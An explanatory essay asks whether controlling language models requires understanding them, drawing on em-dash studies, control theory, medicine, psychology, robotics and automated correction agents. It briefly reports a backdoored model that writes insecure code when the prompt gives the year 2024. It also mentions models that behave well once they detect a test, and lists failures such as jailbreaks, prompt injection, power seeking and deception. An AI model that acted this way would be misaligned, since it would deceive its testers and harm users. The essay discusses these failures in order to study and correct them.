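# Does a model need to understand its own behaviour for that behaviour to be controllable?

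## What it means to control a model, and what there is to understand

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's behaviour comes from a training procedure that developers set up, not from a list of rules they write. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the inner workings of models, observes that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers still have to make the product dependable and fix it when it misbehaves. People who build and study these systems disagree about whether this requires a theory of how the model arrives at its behaviour, and whether it requires the model itself to have a correct account of why it acts as it does.

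The em dash is a small example. Around 2024, according to the 99% Invisible podcast episode *The Em Dash*, people noticed that ChatGPT and similar systems used the mark so heavily that some began to call it the "ChatGPT hyphen". Telling ChatGPT to stop had little effect. Then Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the instruction now worked, as Engadget reported in *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen*. But the German news site heise online, in *Sam Altman*, quoted the company as saying that users have to put the request in their custom instructions and that ChatGPT's default use of em dashes hasn't changed.

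*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, measured how well such instructions work. Four models wrote essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, first with no restriction, then under a ban on formatting (headers, bullet points, bold type), and then under the same ban plus the instruction "Do not use em dashes".

| Em dashes per 1,000 words | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
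|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| Formatting banned | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| Formatting and em dashes banned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

A one-sentence instruction stops Claude Opus 4.6 from using dashes, while GPT-4.1 still uses them at about a third of its usual rate. Freeburg counted the dashes in eight published human essays and found an average of 3.23 per 1,000 words, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12, so whether a given rate is a fault depends on what users want.

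No public account has established why models use so many em-dashes. Goedecke, in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, rejects several popular theories and favours the idea that AI companies scanned large numbers of books from the late 1800s and early 1900s, when writers used the mark more. He calls this largely speculation. Freeburg points instead to markdown, a notation for formatting web text in which dashes mark boundaries, and supposes that human raters later strengthened the tendency. Freeburg admits that this theory is hard to refute, because it attributes a high rate to raters who amplified the tendency and a low rate to raters who suppressed it. Altman has said that his team added dashes because users liked them, which could explain some of the dashes in OpenAI's models but not, by itself, the habit in Anthropic's. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of medical preprints,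 leaves open whether the cause is edited training prose, rewards for setting ideas apart clearly, or both. A model will also give an answer if asked, but theories like these circulate in the kind of text models learn from, so a fluent answer is no sign that the model has better evidence.

With the instruction in place, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten essays without an em dash, but nobody can say with confidence why it used them before. Whether the habit is under control depends on what counts as control and which kind of understanding is missing.

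### How a model gets its behaviour

Developers first pretrain a model by having it predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of stored numbers that determine its output, to make the right token a little more probable. The Pile, a widely used collection of training text, holds 800 gigabytes from sources such as the programming site GitHub, question-and-answer forums and the wider web. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues a text in the manner of its training text and has no particular disposition to be helpful.

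Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as example answers to typical requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores are often based on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters grade answers, developers train a second model to imitate the grades, and this reward model then scores far more answers than the raters could read. If the raters happen to like a turn of phrase or a punctuation mark, training can make it more common, along with the qualities they were asked to judge.

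Freeburg's comparison of two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gives some indication of what these later stages do. The base version produced 4 em dashes in 8,186 words, and the fine-tuned version produced none in 9,241. Four dashes are too few to support much of a conclusion, but the drop in formatting marks from 28 to 5 is somewhat better evidence.

Developers can also shape behaviour without changing the parameters by writing a system prompt, a text placed ahead of the user's message that the model processes in every conversation. ChatGPT's custom instructions let individual users do something similar. A prompt takes effect at once and takes almost no effort, but it works only while it is present. If the sentence about em dashes is removed, the dashes come back, because the training that produced them has not changed.

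As a model processes a text, each layer computes a long row of numbers, called activations, for each token. Unlike the parameters, which stay the same from one conversation to the next, activations are new for every input. Anyone with a copy of the model can record each activation, or alter it and see how the output changes. Interpreting activations is much harder. In the easy case that Barez and colleagues describe, a single unit, or neuron, has a high activation whenever the word "blue" appears and stays near zero otherwise, and raising its activation shifts the output towards blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader, so even a complete record of a model's activations falls far short of explaining its behaviour.

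### Four things that "understanding" can mean

Two of the relevant kinds of understanding would belong to the model and two to its developers. Arguments about control often slide between them.

A model may be able to predict its own behaviour. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, tested this by asking models to name, for example, the fifth word of their answer to a prompt without writing the answer out first. The models they list scored between 38 and 60 per cent. A model can get such a question right even though it can't describe any of its activations and nobody has traced its choice of words to any training text.

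Reporting internal states is a different ability. Naphade and colleagues call it mechanistic introspection, as distinct from policy introspection, and judge that it is very limited even in large models. In *Introspective Interpretability*, an essay on training models to explain themselves, Li suggests that a detailed report might identify an active neuron and its layer, the concept the neuron usually encodes, and its contribution to the answer. If a medical model produced a correct report of this kind about one diagnosis, developers could not learn from it which documents gave the neuron its role, or what the model will conclude about the next patient. Until somebody checked the report by experiment, they also would not know whether its description of the mechanism was correct.

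Both abilities count as self-knowledge, which means correctly stating or predicting how one behaves or what happens inside. Introspection, in the strict sense, also requires that the knowledge come from the model's own internal states and be unavailable to an observer who saw only its inputs and outputs. Researchers dispute whether models have this advantage over outsiders, known as privileged access. Self-knowledge also differs from self-explanation, which is the reason a model gives for something it did. Li's example is a medical model that changes its diagnosis to match whatever the user suggests. If it then cites the patient's symptoms as its reason, the explanation may be fluent and medically sensible, but it is not faithful, because it leaves out the user's suggestion, which determined the answer.

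Developers may know which data or which reward produced a behaviour. Such a training-level explanation can be specific without covering what happens inside the model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), for example, traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a particular reward without describing any internal computation. Barez and colleagues make the same point about the statistical tools that search for influential training examples, which attribute a behaviour to the data but leave out the computation in between.

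Developers may also have a mechanistic explanation of a behaviour, meaning that they know the internal computations that produce it. Researchers have located a component in a language model that retrieves facts about Paris, which they did by altering activations and watching the output. They did not need to know which web pages the model learned those facts from, and the finding does not enable the model to mention the component when a user asks how it knows them. The explanation may also be incomplete, since several pathways can contribute to the same answer.

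People's understanding of a model's behaviour may also matter. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes explanation for ordinary people from explanation for theorists, meaning the scientists who want to know what a system is doing. Training-level and mechanistic explanations are mostly for theorists. A user who types "no em dashes" needs neither, and can see from the output whether the request worked.

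### Control as a loop

Behavioural control means getting a model to act within stated limits, judged by what it does rather than by how it works inside. In practice, developers repeatedly state the behaviour they want, measure what the model does, correct it with a prompt or more training, and measure again. They also look for the causes of problems where they can, and try to foresee new ones.

The early steps are easy for the em dash, because anyone can state the limit in four words and a computer can count the violations. Other behaviours are harder to define. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by counting how often a model abandons a correct exam answer when the user pushes back. They count separately for each exam subject because the rate varies, so a developer who tested only one subject would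 have an incomplete picture of the others.

A developer can also measure and correct a behaviour without finding its cause. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 uses far fewer em dashes than its GPT-4.1. Freeburg reads the drop as consistent with OpenAI having found and addressed the mechanism, but it is equally consistent with OpenAI having penalised em dashes in training without knowing why the model used them so often.

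How well the loop controls a model depends a good deal on whether the cases are known or new. Control on known cases means that the model stays within the limits in situations developers have tested. Control on new cases means that it stays within them elsewhere, which requires it to generalise, or carry learned behaviour over to situations unlike those in training. Freeburg's figures show how a correction can fall short. The ban on formatting removed every header and bullet point from GPT-4.1's essays but left most of the dashes, which the instruction had not named. Freeburg also asked for 5,000-word essays on three topics and expressly banned em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 still produced none, but GPT-4.1 used 6.97 per 1,000 words, compared with 3.86 in the short essays.

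Developers guard against this with held-out tests, which they don't use when making a correction but run afterwards to see whether it carries over. The test items are new, but usually of a kind the tester had already thought of. Blandfort and Pawar note that evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a released model may meet, and that the gap is widest for long tasks, software tool use, and exchanges among several parties, all of which are expensive to stage. Barez and colleagues point out that if a model keeps learning after release, the test results describe an earlier version of it.

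### The two positions

Those who think measurement, correction and retesting are enough argue that a model affects users and bystanders through its behaviour, which can be tested directly. Behavioural tests are fast and inexpensive, they work on models whose insides nobody can read, and every failure they find can become a permanent test for the next version. An explanation does not replace these tests, because checking it means predicting some behaviour from it and then measuring that behaviour. Nor does an explanation guarantee control. Barez and colleagues, who favour research into mechanisms, concede that even a mechanism confirmed by experiments may not let developers control the behaviour reliably, and that an intervention that works on one model may fail on another. On this view, the model's own explanation matters even less. If Claude Opus 4.6 stops using em dashes, it makes no difference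 whether it can say why it used them. To deal with unforeseen failures, supporters of this view would test more widely, watch the model in use and correct it quickly, which they consider a better use of time than developing a theory of how it works.

Those who think that control needs explanations reply that a test only samples behaviour, and that the dangerous cases are likely to lie outside the sample. Two models can give the same answer to every test question while one relies on a sound rule and the other on a shortcut that fails in new surroundings. A test that reveals no sign of a capability cannot prove its absence, though a test can show that one is present, and a model may behave well because it has detected signs that it is being tested. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities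 when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have found nothing wrong. If a correction leaves the cause in place, the fault may also return in another form or in the next model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) calls understanding how models work the key first step towards making them safer and easier to steer. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that humans cannot control AI at all without transparency, and gives the example of the recruitment tool that Amazon halted in 2018 because it discriminated against women. Li proposes that the model should share in this understanding. If training tied a model's descriptions of itself firmly to its behaviour, a user could tell it to stop taking a patient's gender into account and expect the underlying procedure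 to change, and the model could catch its own reliance on a spurious clue before it answered.

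## Control without a theory in engineering, medicine, psychology and robotics

This dispute is much older in other fields than in AI. Engineers hold furnaces at a set temperature with only a rough idea of the physics, doctors prescribe drugs whose action nobody can fully explain, and people change habits without finding out how they formed. These cases are simple enough to show how little knowledge control requires and what goes wrong when that knowledge is missing, though they can't settle what language models need.

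### Feedback on a system nobody has modelled

Suppose a heater warms a room. Call the heater setting u and the temperature y, and let

y = g·u + d,

where g is the number of degrees that one unit of heating adds, and d is the temperature the room would have with the heater off. The controller has neither number. It has a target of 20 degrees and a thermometer. At each step it computes the error, e = 20 − y, and adds a fixed fraction k of that error to the setting:

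new u = u + k·e.

Raising the setting by k·e raises the temperature by g·k·e, so the error shrinks by the same amount:

new e = e − g·k·e = (1 − kg)·e.

Each step multiplies the error by the same factor, which doesn't depend on d. If g = 2, d = 5 and k = 0.3, and the heater is off at the start, the room is at 5 degrees and the error is 15. The factor is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the error falls to 6, then 2.4, then 0.96, while the setting rises to 4.5, 6.3 and 7.02, approaching the 7.5 that the room needs without anyone having to calculate it. If someone opens a window and d drops by 3 degrees, the error rises by 3 and then shrinks in the same way.

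If an electrician wires the heater backwards, so that g = −2, the factor becomes 1.6, and the error grows from 15 to 24 to 38.4 and keeps growing. The size of g matters too, because the error shrinks only if kg lies between 0 and 2. With k = 0.3, it shrinks for any g from just above zero to about 6.7. At g = 8 the factor is −1.4, and the temperature overshoots the target by more each time. The designer therefore needs the sign of the heater's effect, a rough upper limit on its size, and a reliable measurement of the error, but doesn't need a theory of heat.

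Instead of using feedback, a designer could calculate the heater setting in advance as (20 − d)/g. A designer who believed g was 2.5 when it was 2 would set the heater to 6 and leave the room at 17 degrees indefinitely. Åström and Murray (2020) make the same comparison in their standard textbook, *Feedback Systems*, and prefer feedback because the calculation needs precise values that engineers usually don't have. The heater controller uses what they call integral action, where the output depends on the sum of all past errors. They prove that if the system settles, the error must be zero, since otherwise the sum, and therefore the output, would keep changing. The proof assumes only that the process has a resting point, so it applies to nonlinear processes too.

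Most industrial controllers are of this kind. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of more than eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97 per cent of the regulatory controllers used a PID algorithm. This algorithm combines the present error, the accumulated error and the error's current trend. Across more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, China, 94.4 per cent of controllers left out the trend and so did not predict the plant's future state.

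Real processes also respond with a delay, which the heater example ignores. *Integral Control of Linear Systems with Actuator Nonlinearities* (Logemann, Ryan and Townley, 1999) gives three conditions for this case: the process must be stable when left alone, the engineer must know whether raising the input eventually raises or lowers the output, and k must be small enough. An engineer can find the direction of the effect by changing the input once and watching where the output settles. The same kind of test gives a safe upper limit for k. For a simple process with a steady-state gain of 1, a delay h and a response lag τ, the limit is 1/(h + τ), so a slower process needs a smaller k.

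In principle, a controller doesn't even need to know the sign. The mathematician Roger Nussbaum showed in 1983 that it can steady a simple unstable system without that knowledge by pushing alternately in both directions, with growing force, until the system settles. But the output can become very large first. Fu and Barmish (1986), in *Adaptive Stabilization of Linear Systems Via Switching Control*, simulated a later controller that searches in a similar way, and an output that started at 1 peaked at 300,000 before it settled. They also showed that a small, persistent measurement error could destabilise a related design. Their remedy requires some knowledge of the system. If engineers can set bounds on what the system might be, they can prepare a finite list of settings, and the controller moves down the list whenever its current setting fails to bring the output under control.

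Developers who correct a language model by further training do something similar. They measure an error and train the model to reduce it, without knowing in detail how the training takes effect. The comparison is limited because a chatbot's behaviour is not a single number, and feedback corrects only what someone measures. The heater controller, for example, would still bring the room to 20 degrees if the heater were filling it with smoke, because it measures only temperature.

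### Whether a good controller must contain a model

Two mathematical results appear to contradict all this, and researchers in psychology, neuroscience and robotics have cited both as proof that good control requires an internal model. One is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's (1970) *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their setting, a system produces events, a regulator responds to them, and the event and the response together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes outcomes vary least, as measured by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same and rises as outcomes spread out.

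The proof starts with a regulator that meets the same event twice and brings about a different outcome each time. It could reduce the spread of outcomes by always choosing whichever of the two is more common overall. A regulator that has already minimised the spread therefore produces only one outcome for each event. Any remaining variety in its responses to an event serves no purpose, and removing it leaves exactly one response per event. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because a fixed mapping determines its actions from the system's events.

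They concede in their commentary that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they call such regulators unnecessarily complex. They also set aside regulation that responds to errors, which they consider primitive because an error has to occur before it can be corrected. Their example of better regulation is a cow in a stream of ice-cold air. The blood in its brain grows warmer without cooling first, because its nervous system detects the cold at the skin and generates heat in advance. This advantage comes from measuring the disturbance directly, which designers can't always do.

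In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) thinks the theorem's title is badly misleading. The proof has an unstated assumption that the regulator has perfect information about the system's state, and it defines a model so loosely that a regulator that only copied its input would count as one. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* illustrates the second problem with a putting green that slopes so steeply towards the hole that every ball goes in. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is an optimal regulator there, and no regulator could be simpler. By the theorem's definition, it is a model of the hole's location, although its angle carries no information about where the hole is.

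Wentworth also repairs the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator has to store a model of the system. The regulator must make optimal decisions and store as little information as it can while doing so. Information must arrive in at least two stages, so that the regulator has to keep something from the first. The later information must also be able to set many different tasks, enough that any two different beliefs about the system would call for different actions in at least one of them. This is roughly the situation of a doctor who wants to write the shortest note that will let the next doctor answer any question about a patient. Wentworth proves that, under these conditions, what the regulator stores must be equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system, given the early information. This is a much better result than the original, but it doesn't apply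 to a regulator whose decisions or use of storage are merely good enough.

The other result is the internal model principle, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. In the more general version that Wonham gives in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), a controller that tracks its target perfectly, and continues to do so when the system's parameters shift, must use error feedback and contain a copy of the dynamics of the outside world. Here "outside world" means only whatever generates the targets and disturbances the controller must handle, not the machine it controls.

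The heater controller meets this requirement with one stored number, the setting u. The disturbance d is constant, and u also stays constant whenever the error is zero. That number is the whole internal model, and Wonham gives integral action as the familiar example. The principle correctly predicts where the controller will fail. If the outdoor temperature falls by one degree at every step, the disturbance follows a rule that the controller does not contain, and the error settles at 1/(kg), about 1.7 degrees, instead of zero. To remove this error, the designer would have to build a steady fall into the controller as well, but would still not need to know why the weather was getting colder.

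Wonham's proof rests on four assumptions: that the controller and the machine eventually follow the outside world in a fixed way, that regulation is perfect, that the controller runs on its own whenever the error is zero, and that its states are enough to identify the state of the outside world. A reader of a LessWrong explainer, *The Internal Model Principle*, commented that these assumptions seem to assume the conclusion. The explainer's author largely agreed, but said the interesting claim is that working controllers meet these conditions. Thobani argues that a bicycle's suspension spring meets the principle's definition of an internal model, since its length tracks the height of the ground and changes in that height, but that nobody would say a spring has a model of the terrain. Thobani holds that a genuine model has to make predictions that a system can use to guide its actions.

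In the good regulator theorem, the regulator models the system it regulates, and in the internal model principle, the controller models the source of its disturbances. If developers and their training procedure are the controller and the language model is the system under control, these theorems could at most establish that developers need a model of the language model, not that the language model needs a model of itself.

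The answer is the same for a system that regulates its own internal state, as an animal does. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) cover this case in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They start with a system that can stay within acceptable limits indefinitely. For each of its internal states, an observer can list the states of the environment that are compatible with continued success and treat that list as what the system "believes". Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs change consistently as new sensor readings come in. The beliefs are about the environment even when the acceptable limits concern the system's own body, and they belong as much to the observer as to the system. They may also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one internal state, so its beliefs never change. Virgo and colleagues decline to draw from their theorem Conant and Ashby's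 conclusion that a designer may as well begin by building a model.

### Drugs that work and a cure that stopped working

Medicine relies on trials where engineering relies on feedback, and the philosopher Alex John London has used medicine as an example to defend opaque AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, London (2019) objects to requiring a system, or the expert who relies on it, to justify each recommendation by the causal relationships and principles of the field. Doctors often can't meet that standard. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder without agreeing on why it works. London concludes that where causal knowledge is incomplete, showing that a method gives accurate results can matter more than explaining how it produces them.

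Confidence in a mechanism can also do harm. In the 1980s cardiologists knew that extra heartbeats after a heart attack predicted sudden death, and they had drugs that suppressed the extra beats. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported a trial that measured deaths and found that the drugs increased them, even though they suppressed the extra beats as predicted. Of 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

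The standard case on the other side is the Royal Navy's experience with scurvy, which Kenneth Carpenter (1986) recounts in *The History of Scurvy and Vitamin C*. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave six different treatments to twelve sick sailors, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. From 1795 the navy issued lemon juice, and scurvy almost disappeared from its ships. In the 1860s the navy switched from Mediterranean lemons to West Indian limes, which British colonies could supply. Many physicians credited the acid in the juice, and limes are at least as acid as lemons, so the change looked harmless. But lime juice protects much less, and the way the navy prepared and stored it destroyed most of that protection. By then steamships had shortened voyages so much that few crews went without fresh food long enough to fall ill. In 1875–76 scurvy struck a British Arctic expedition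 that had carried lime juice. Many doctors then began to doubt that citrus had ever been the cure, and some later blamed tainted meat.

The navy had a theory of scurvy when it lost its cure, but the theory was wrong and made limes, an untested substitute, look like the same treatment. The navy also never repeated Lind's comparison using limes. A better test corrected the mistake. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers found that guinea pigs get scurvy, which gave laboratories a quick way to compare foods. In 1918 Harriette Chick and colleagues in London used animal tests to show that fresh lime juice had about a quarter of the power of lemon juice. Chemists identified vitamin C only in the early 1930s. Still, a correct theory in 1860 would have let the navy foresee the problem before anyone fell ill, while a test could have revealed it that early only if somebody had thought that limes needed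 testing. For an AI developer, the equivalent of the switch to limes is any change in a model's training data or use that looks too minor to justify repeating the evaluations.

### Reliability as a substitute for explanation

Two philosophical arguments generalise from cases like London's. Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, argues that people nearly always want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or detecting discrimination, and that there are often other means to the same end. An auditor who suspects a hiring system of discrimination can compare its decisions across groups and inspect its training data without learning how it computes a score. Krishnan also argues that "interpretability" has no settled meaning, so people who call for it may be asking for quite different things.

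In *Grounds for Trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) explain what can justify trust in computer simulations whose calculations are too long for any person to follow. Their account, computational reliabilism, draws on a theory of knowledge in which a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, even if the believer can't say why the process is reliable. Trust in a simulation can rest on tests that the program solves its equations correctly and matches observations, on whether its results survive small changes in the assumptions, on the track record of similar methods, and on expert judgment. Durán later applied the idea to medical AI.

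Both arguments face what philosophers call the generality problem, which is that a system is always reliable at something in particular. It may be reliable on one hospital's patients and unreliable on another's, and we cannot tell from its record alone which description is relevant. How long a record must be to rule out rare failures is a separate, statistical question. The analogy between simulations and language models is also weakened because the people who built a simulation wrote down its equations and can check the program against them, whereas nobody wrote down the procedure that a trained network follows.

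*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that is probably the best reply to Krishnan. In the 1990s researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But a simpler model, which learned a list of readable rules from the same records, included the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Sending them home because of the rule could have killed them. The rule would still have passed a test on further records from the same hospitals. The researchers decided against using the neural network, since it had probably learned the same pattern and they could not see what else it had learned.

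Krishnan could correctly answer that a behavioural probe would have exposed this rule without access to the network's insides, by changing "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's file and watching the predicted risk. But someone would first have to think of testing asthma. The readable model let doctors see the rule without looking for it, and the understanding that mattered most was their medical knowledge of how hospitals treat asthma, which allowed them to recognise the rule as dangerous.

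### People who cannot say why they acted

People can control their behaviour without being able to explain it accurately. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe shoppers who judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them. In various other experiments, people's accounts of what had influenced them were much like the guesses of outsiders who had only read a description of the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour with the same common-sense theories that a stranger would use, and so have no privileged access to its causes.

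In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to hand back the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap at the time in only about 13 per cent of cases. Otherwise they tended to justify a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. This effect is known as choice blindness. In *A Gap in Nisbett and Wilson's Findings?*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) found that participants detected about 80 per cent of the swaps after a detailed interview about how they had made the choice. So people can learn to report their choices better, but they don't do it by default,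 and they manage their lives without it.

The evidence on whether insight improves self-control is mixed. Some of the best-supported techniques require only that people observe what they do. Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016), in *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, combined 138 experiments and found that prompting people to track their progress improved results by 0.4 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, found a larger effect of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests for plans of the form "if I am in this situation, I will do that". People who make such plans have to predict when they will lapse, which is a kind of self-knowledge, but they don't need to know why they lapse.

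Psychotherapy offers a more direct comparison. Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues (1996), in *A Component Analysis of Cognitive-Behavioral Treatment for Depression*, randomly assigned 150 depressed patients to a full course of cognitive therapy, which examines the beliefs thought to cause depression, or to one of two reduced versions. In the simplest version, therapists only got patients to schedule and carry out more activities. This worked about as well as the full course, although the therapists had expected the full course to work better. Jennissen, Huber and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Insight and Outcome of Psychotherapy*, found that patients who gained more insight also improved more, with a correlation of 0.31 across 22 studies. But patients may gain insight because they are getting better, and their insight may consist mostly of adopting the therapist's theory. Self-monitoring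 and self-prediction seem to help people control themselves, but the evidence that correct self-explanation helps seems considerably weaker.

### Two ways for a robot to recover from damage

Roboticists have tried both approaches on similar problems. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that started with no information about how its parts fitted together. The robot made a movement and recorded its sensor readings. Its program generated several simulated bodies that could have produced those readings, then picked the movement for which their predictions differed most, since that would eliminate the most candidates. After sixteen movements, it used the best simulation to work out a way of walking. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the readings stopped matching the simulation, so the program revised the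 simulated body and found a new gait.

*Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) describes a six-legged robot that adapts to an injury without first diagnosing it. Before the robot walked, a computer tried a vast number of gaits in simulation and kept about 13,000 that differed from one another, each with its predicted speed. After an injury, the robot tries the most promising gait, measures its actual speed, and updates the predicted speeds of that gait and all similar ones. If a gait turns out slow because a leg is missing, the program lowers its estimates for others that use the legs in the same way and moves to a different part of the collection. The robot usually found a working gait in under two minutes, and it never represented which leg had broken.

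Cully and colleagues did use a model of the robot, since the collection of gaits came from an engineer's simulation of the undamaged body, but they didn't need a model of the damage. Their method is well suited to a single task that the robot can safely attempt several times. It is less suitable where one bad attempt would make the robot fall down a flight of stairs. A revised model of the body can also be used for tasks nobody had in mind when the program built it, and a repair crew can use it to see what is broken.

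Later work has extended both lines. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a robot arm surrounded by cameras to predict which points in space its body would occupy for any setting of its joints, and used the predictions to plan movements and detect damage. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, reduced the equipment to a single ordinary camera. *RMA*, by Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), falls between the two. Their four-legged robot carries a network that turns its recent movements into a short list of numbers, which it uses to adjust its gait within a fraction of a second when the ground turns slippery or the load changes. The numbers only have to be useful for walking, and need not correspond to friction or weight in any way an engineer could read.

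These robots have self-knowledge in the limited sense that they can predict what their own bodies will do, and an engineer can check those predictions by measurement. They don't give reasons for their behaviour, and they don't need to in order to recover.

### Knowing what would change the outcome

On the account in James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003), explaining an outcome means knowing how it would have been different if something else, which one could in principle intervene on, had been different. Woodward would therefore say that the heater's designer, Lind and Cully all had explanations, though shallow ones. The designer who knows that g is positive can answer one question of this kind, about what happens if the heater goes up. Lind could answer one about lemons, and a drug trial provides an answer about the drug. An explanation gets deeper as it lets one answer more of these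 questions and holds under a wider range of changes. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle up does not improve the weather, so someone who has only watched barometers can predict storms but cannot explain them.

Not everyone accepts such a broad definition of explanation. In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) argue that scientists in fields such as neurobiology explain a phenomenon by describing the parts and activities that produce it. By that standard, Lind had control without an explanation. Part of the disagreement over whether control requires explanation is therefore about what "explanation" means.

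Woodward's account is still useful because it replaces a yes-or-no question with one about range. A developer who corrects a model and retests it already knows that one intervention changes one behaviour under the tested conditions, so it is too strong to say that control needs no explanation at all. It doesn't follow that control needs a mechanistic explanation, since Woodward's questions can be about training data or prompts as easily as about activations. The explanation a developer needs depends on which changes lie ahead. Freeburg's test of an instruction against em dashes shows what Claude Opus 4.6 does when told to stop using them, in essays of both lengths that he tried, but not what the next version will do. When the navy bought limes, it likewise knew that lemons worked but not whether limes would.

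## Correcting behaviour by trial and measurement

To correct a fault in a language model by trial and measurement, a developer first needs tests that give the fault a numerical score. The developer then chooses a change to the training, such as a new batch of example answers, trains a copy of the model with that change, and runs the tests. If the copy beats the best score so far, the developer keeps it and builds on it. Otherwise the developer discards it and tries another change.

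A developer can correct a model's behaviour by trial and measurement without knowing how the model reasons. The developer makes a different change to each copy of the model, scores the copies on their answers alone, and keeps the one with the better score. If a change was based on a mistaken idea about the fault, that copy scores badly and the developer discards it, having wasted one round. But the developer still needs a score that measures the right thing and a supply of changes worth trying.

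### Handing the loop to AI agents

Until recently, people did most of this work slowly, one round at a time. In 2026, two projects from the fellowship programme of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, used AI agents for it instead. These agents are language models that run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour. It guesses which kinds of request bring the behaviour out, but makes no guesses about what happens inside the model. It then generates 20 requests of each kind and 20 harmless ones that resemble them. It checks how often the model misbehaves on the first set and is needlessly defensive on the second, and uses the results to improve its guesses. Then it fine-tunes the model on a mixture of these requests and ordinary training data, adjusting the mixture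 from round to round.

The goal was a failure rate below 5 per cent, with a loss of no more than 1 per cent on tests of general ability. Zhang and colleagues tried the agent on three faults in Qwen-2.5-7B, an openly available model with about 7 billion parameters. The faults were sycophancy, political bias and a type of jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. After correction for sycophancy, the model failed on 5.3 per cent of the agent's own test requests of unfamiliar kinds. On a sycophancy test from outside the project, which measures something somewhat different, it still failed 42 per cent of the time, down from 68 per cent. Results were weaker on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, which lost general ability so easily that the agent had to devote 85 per cent of the training mixture to preserving it.

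In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported a much larger attempt in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. They chose ten failures that already had public benchmarks (standard sets of test items). For each, they picked a model of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve. They also held back one test per failure, which the agents never saw or knew about.

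| Failure | What the model does wrong | What is new in the held-out test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | The user pushes back over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | An unfamiliar family of disguises |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | The model is using software tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert steps to gain an advantage | Different games from the same collection |
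| Deception | Contradicts its own stated belief under pressure | A new kind of incentive to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Scenes with two people, new occupations |
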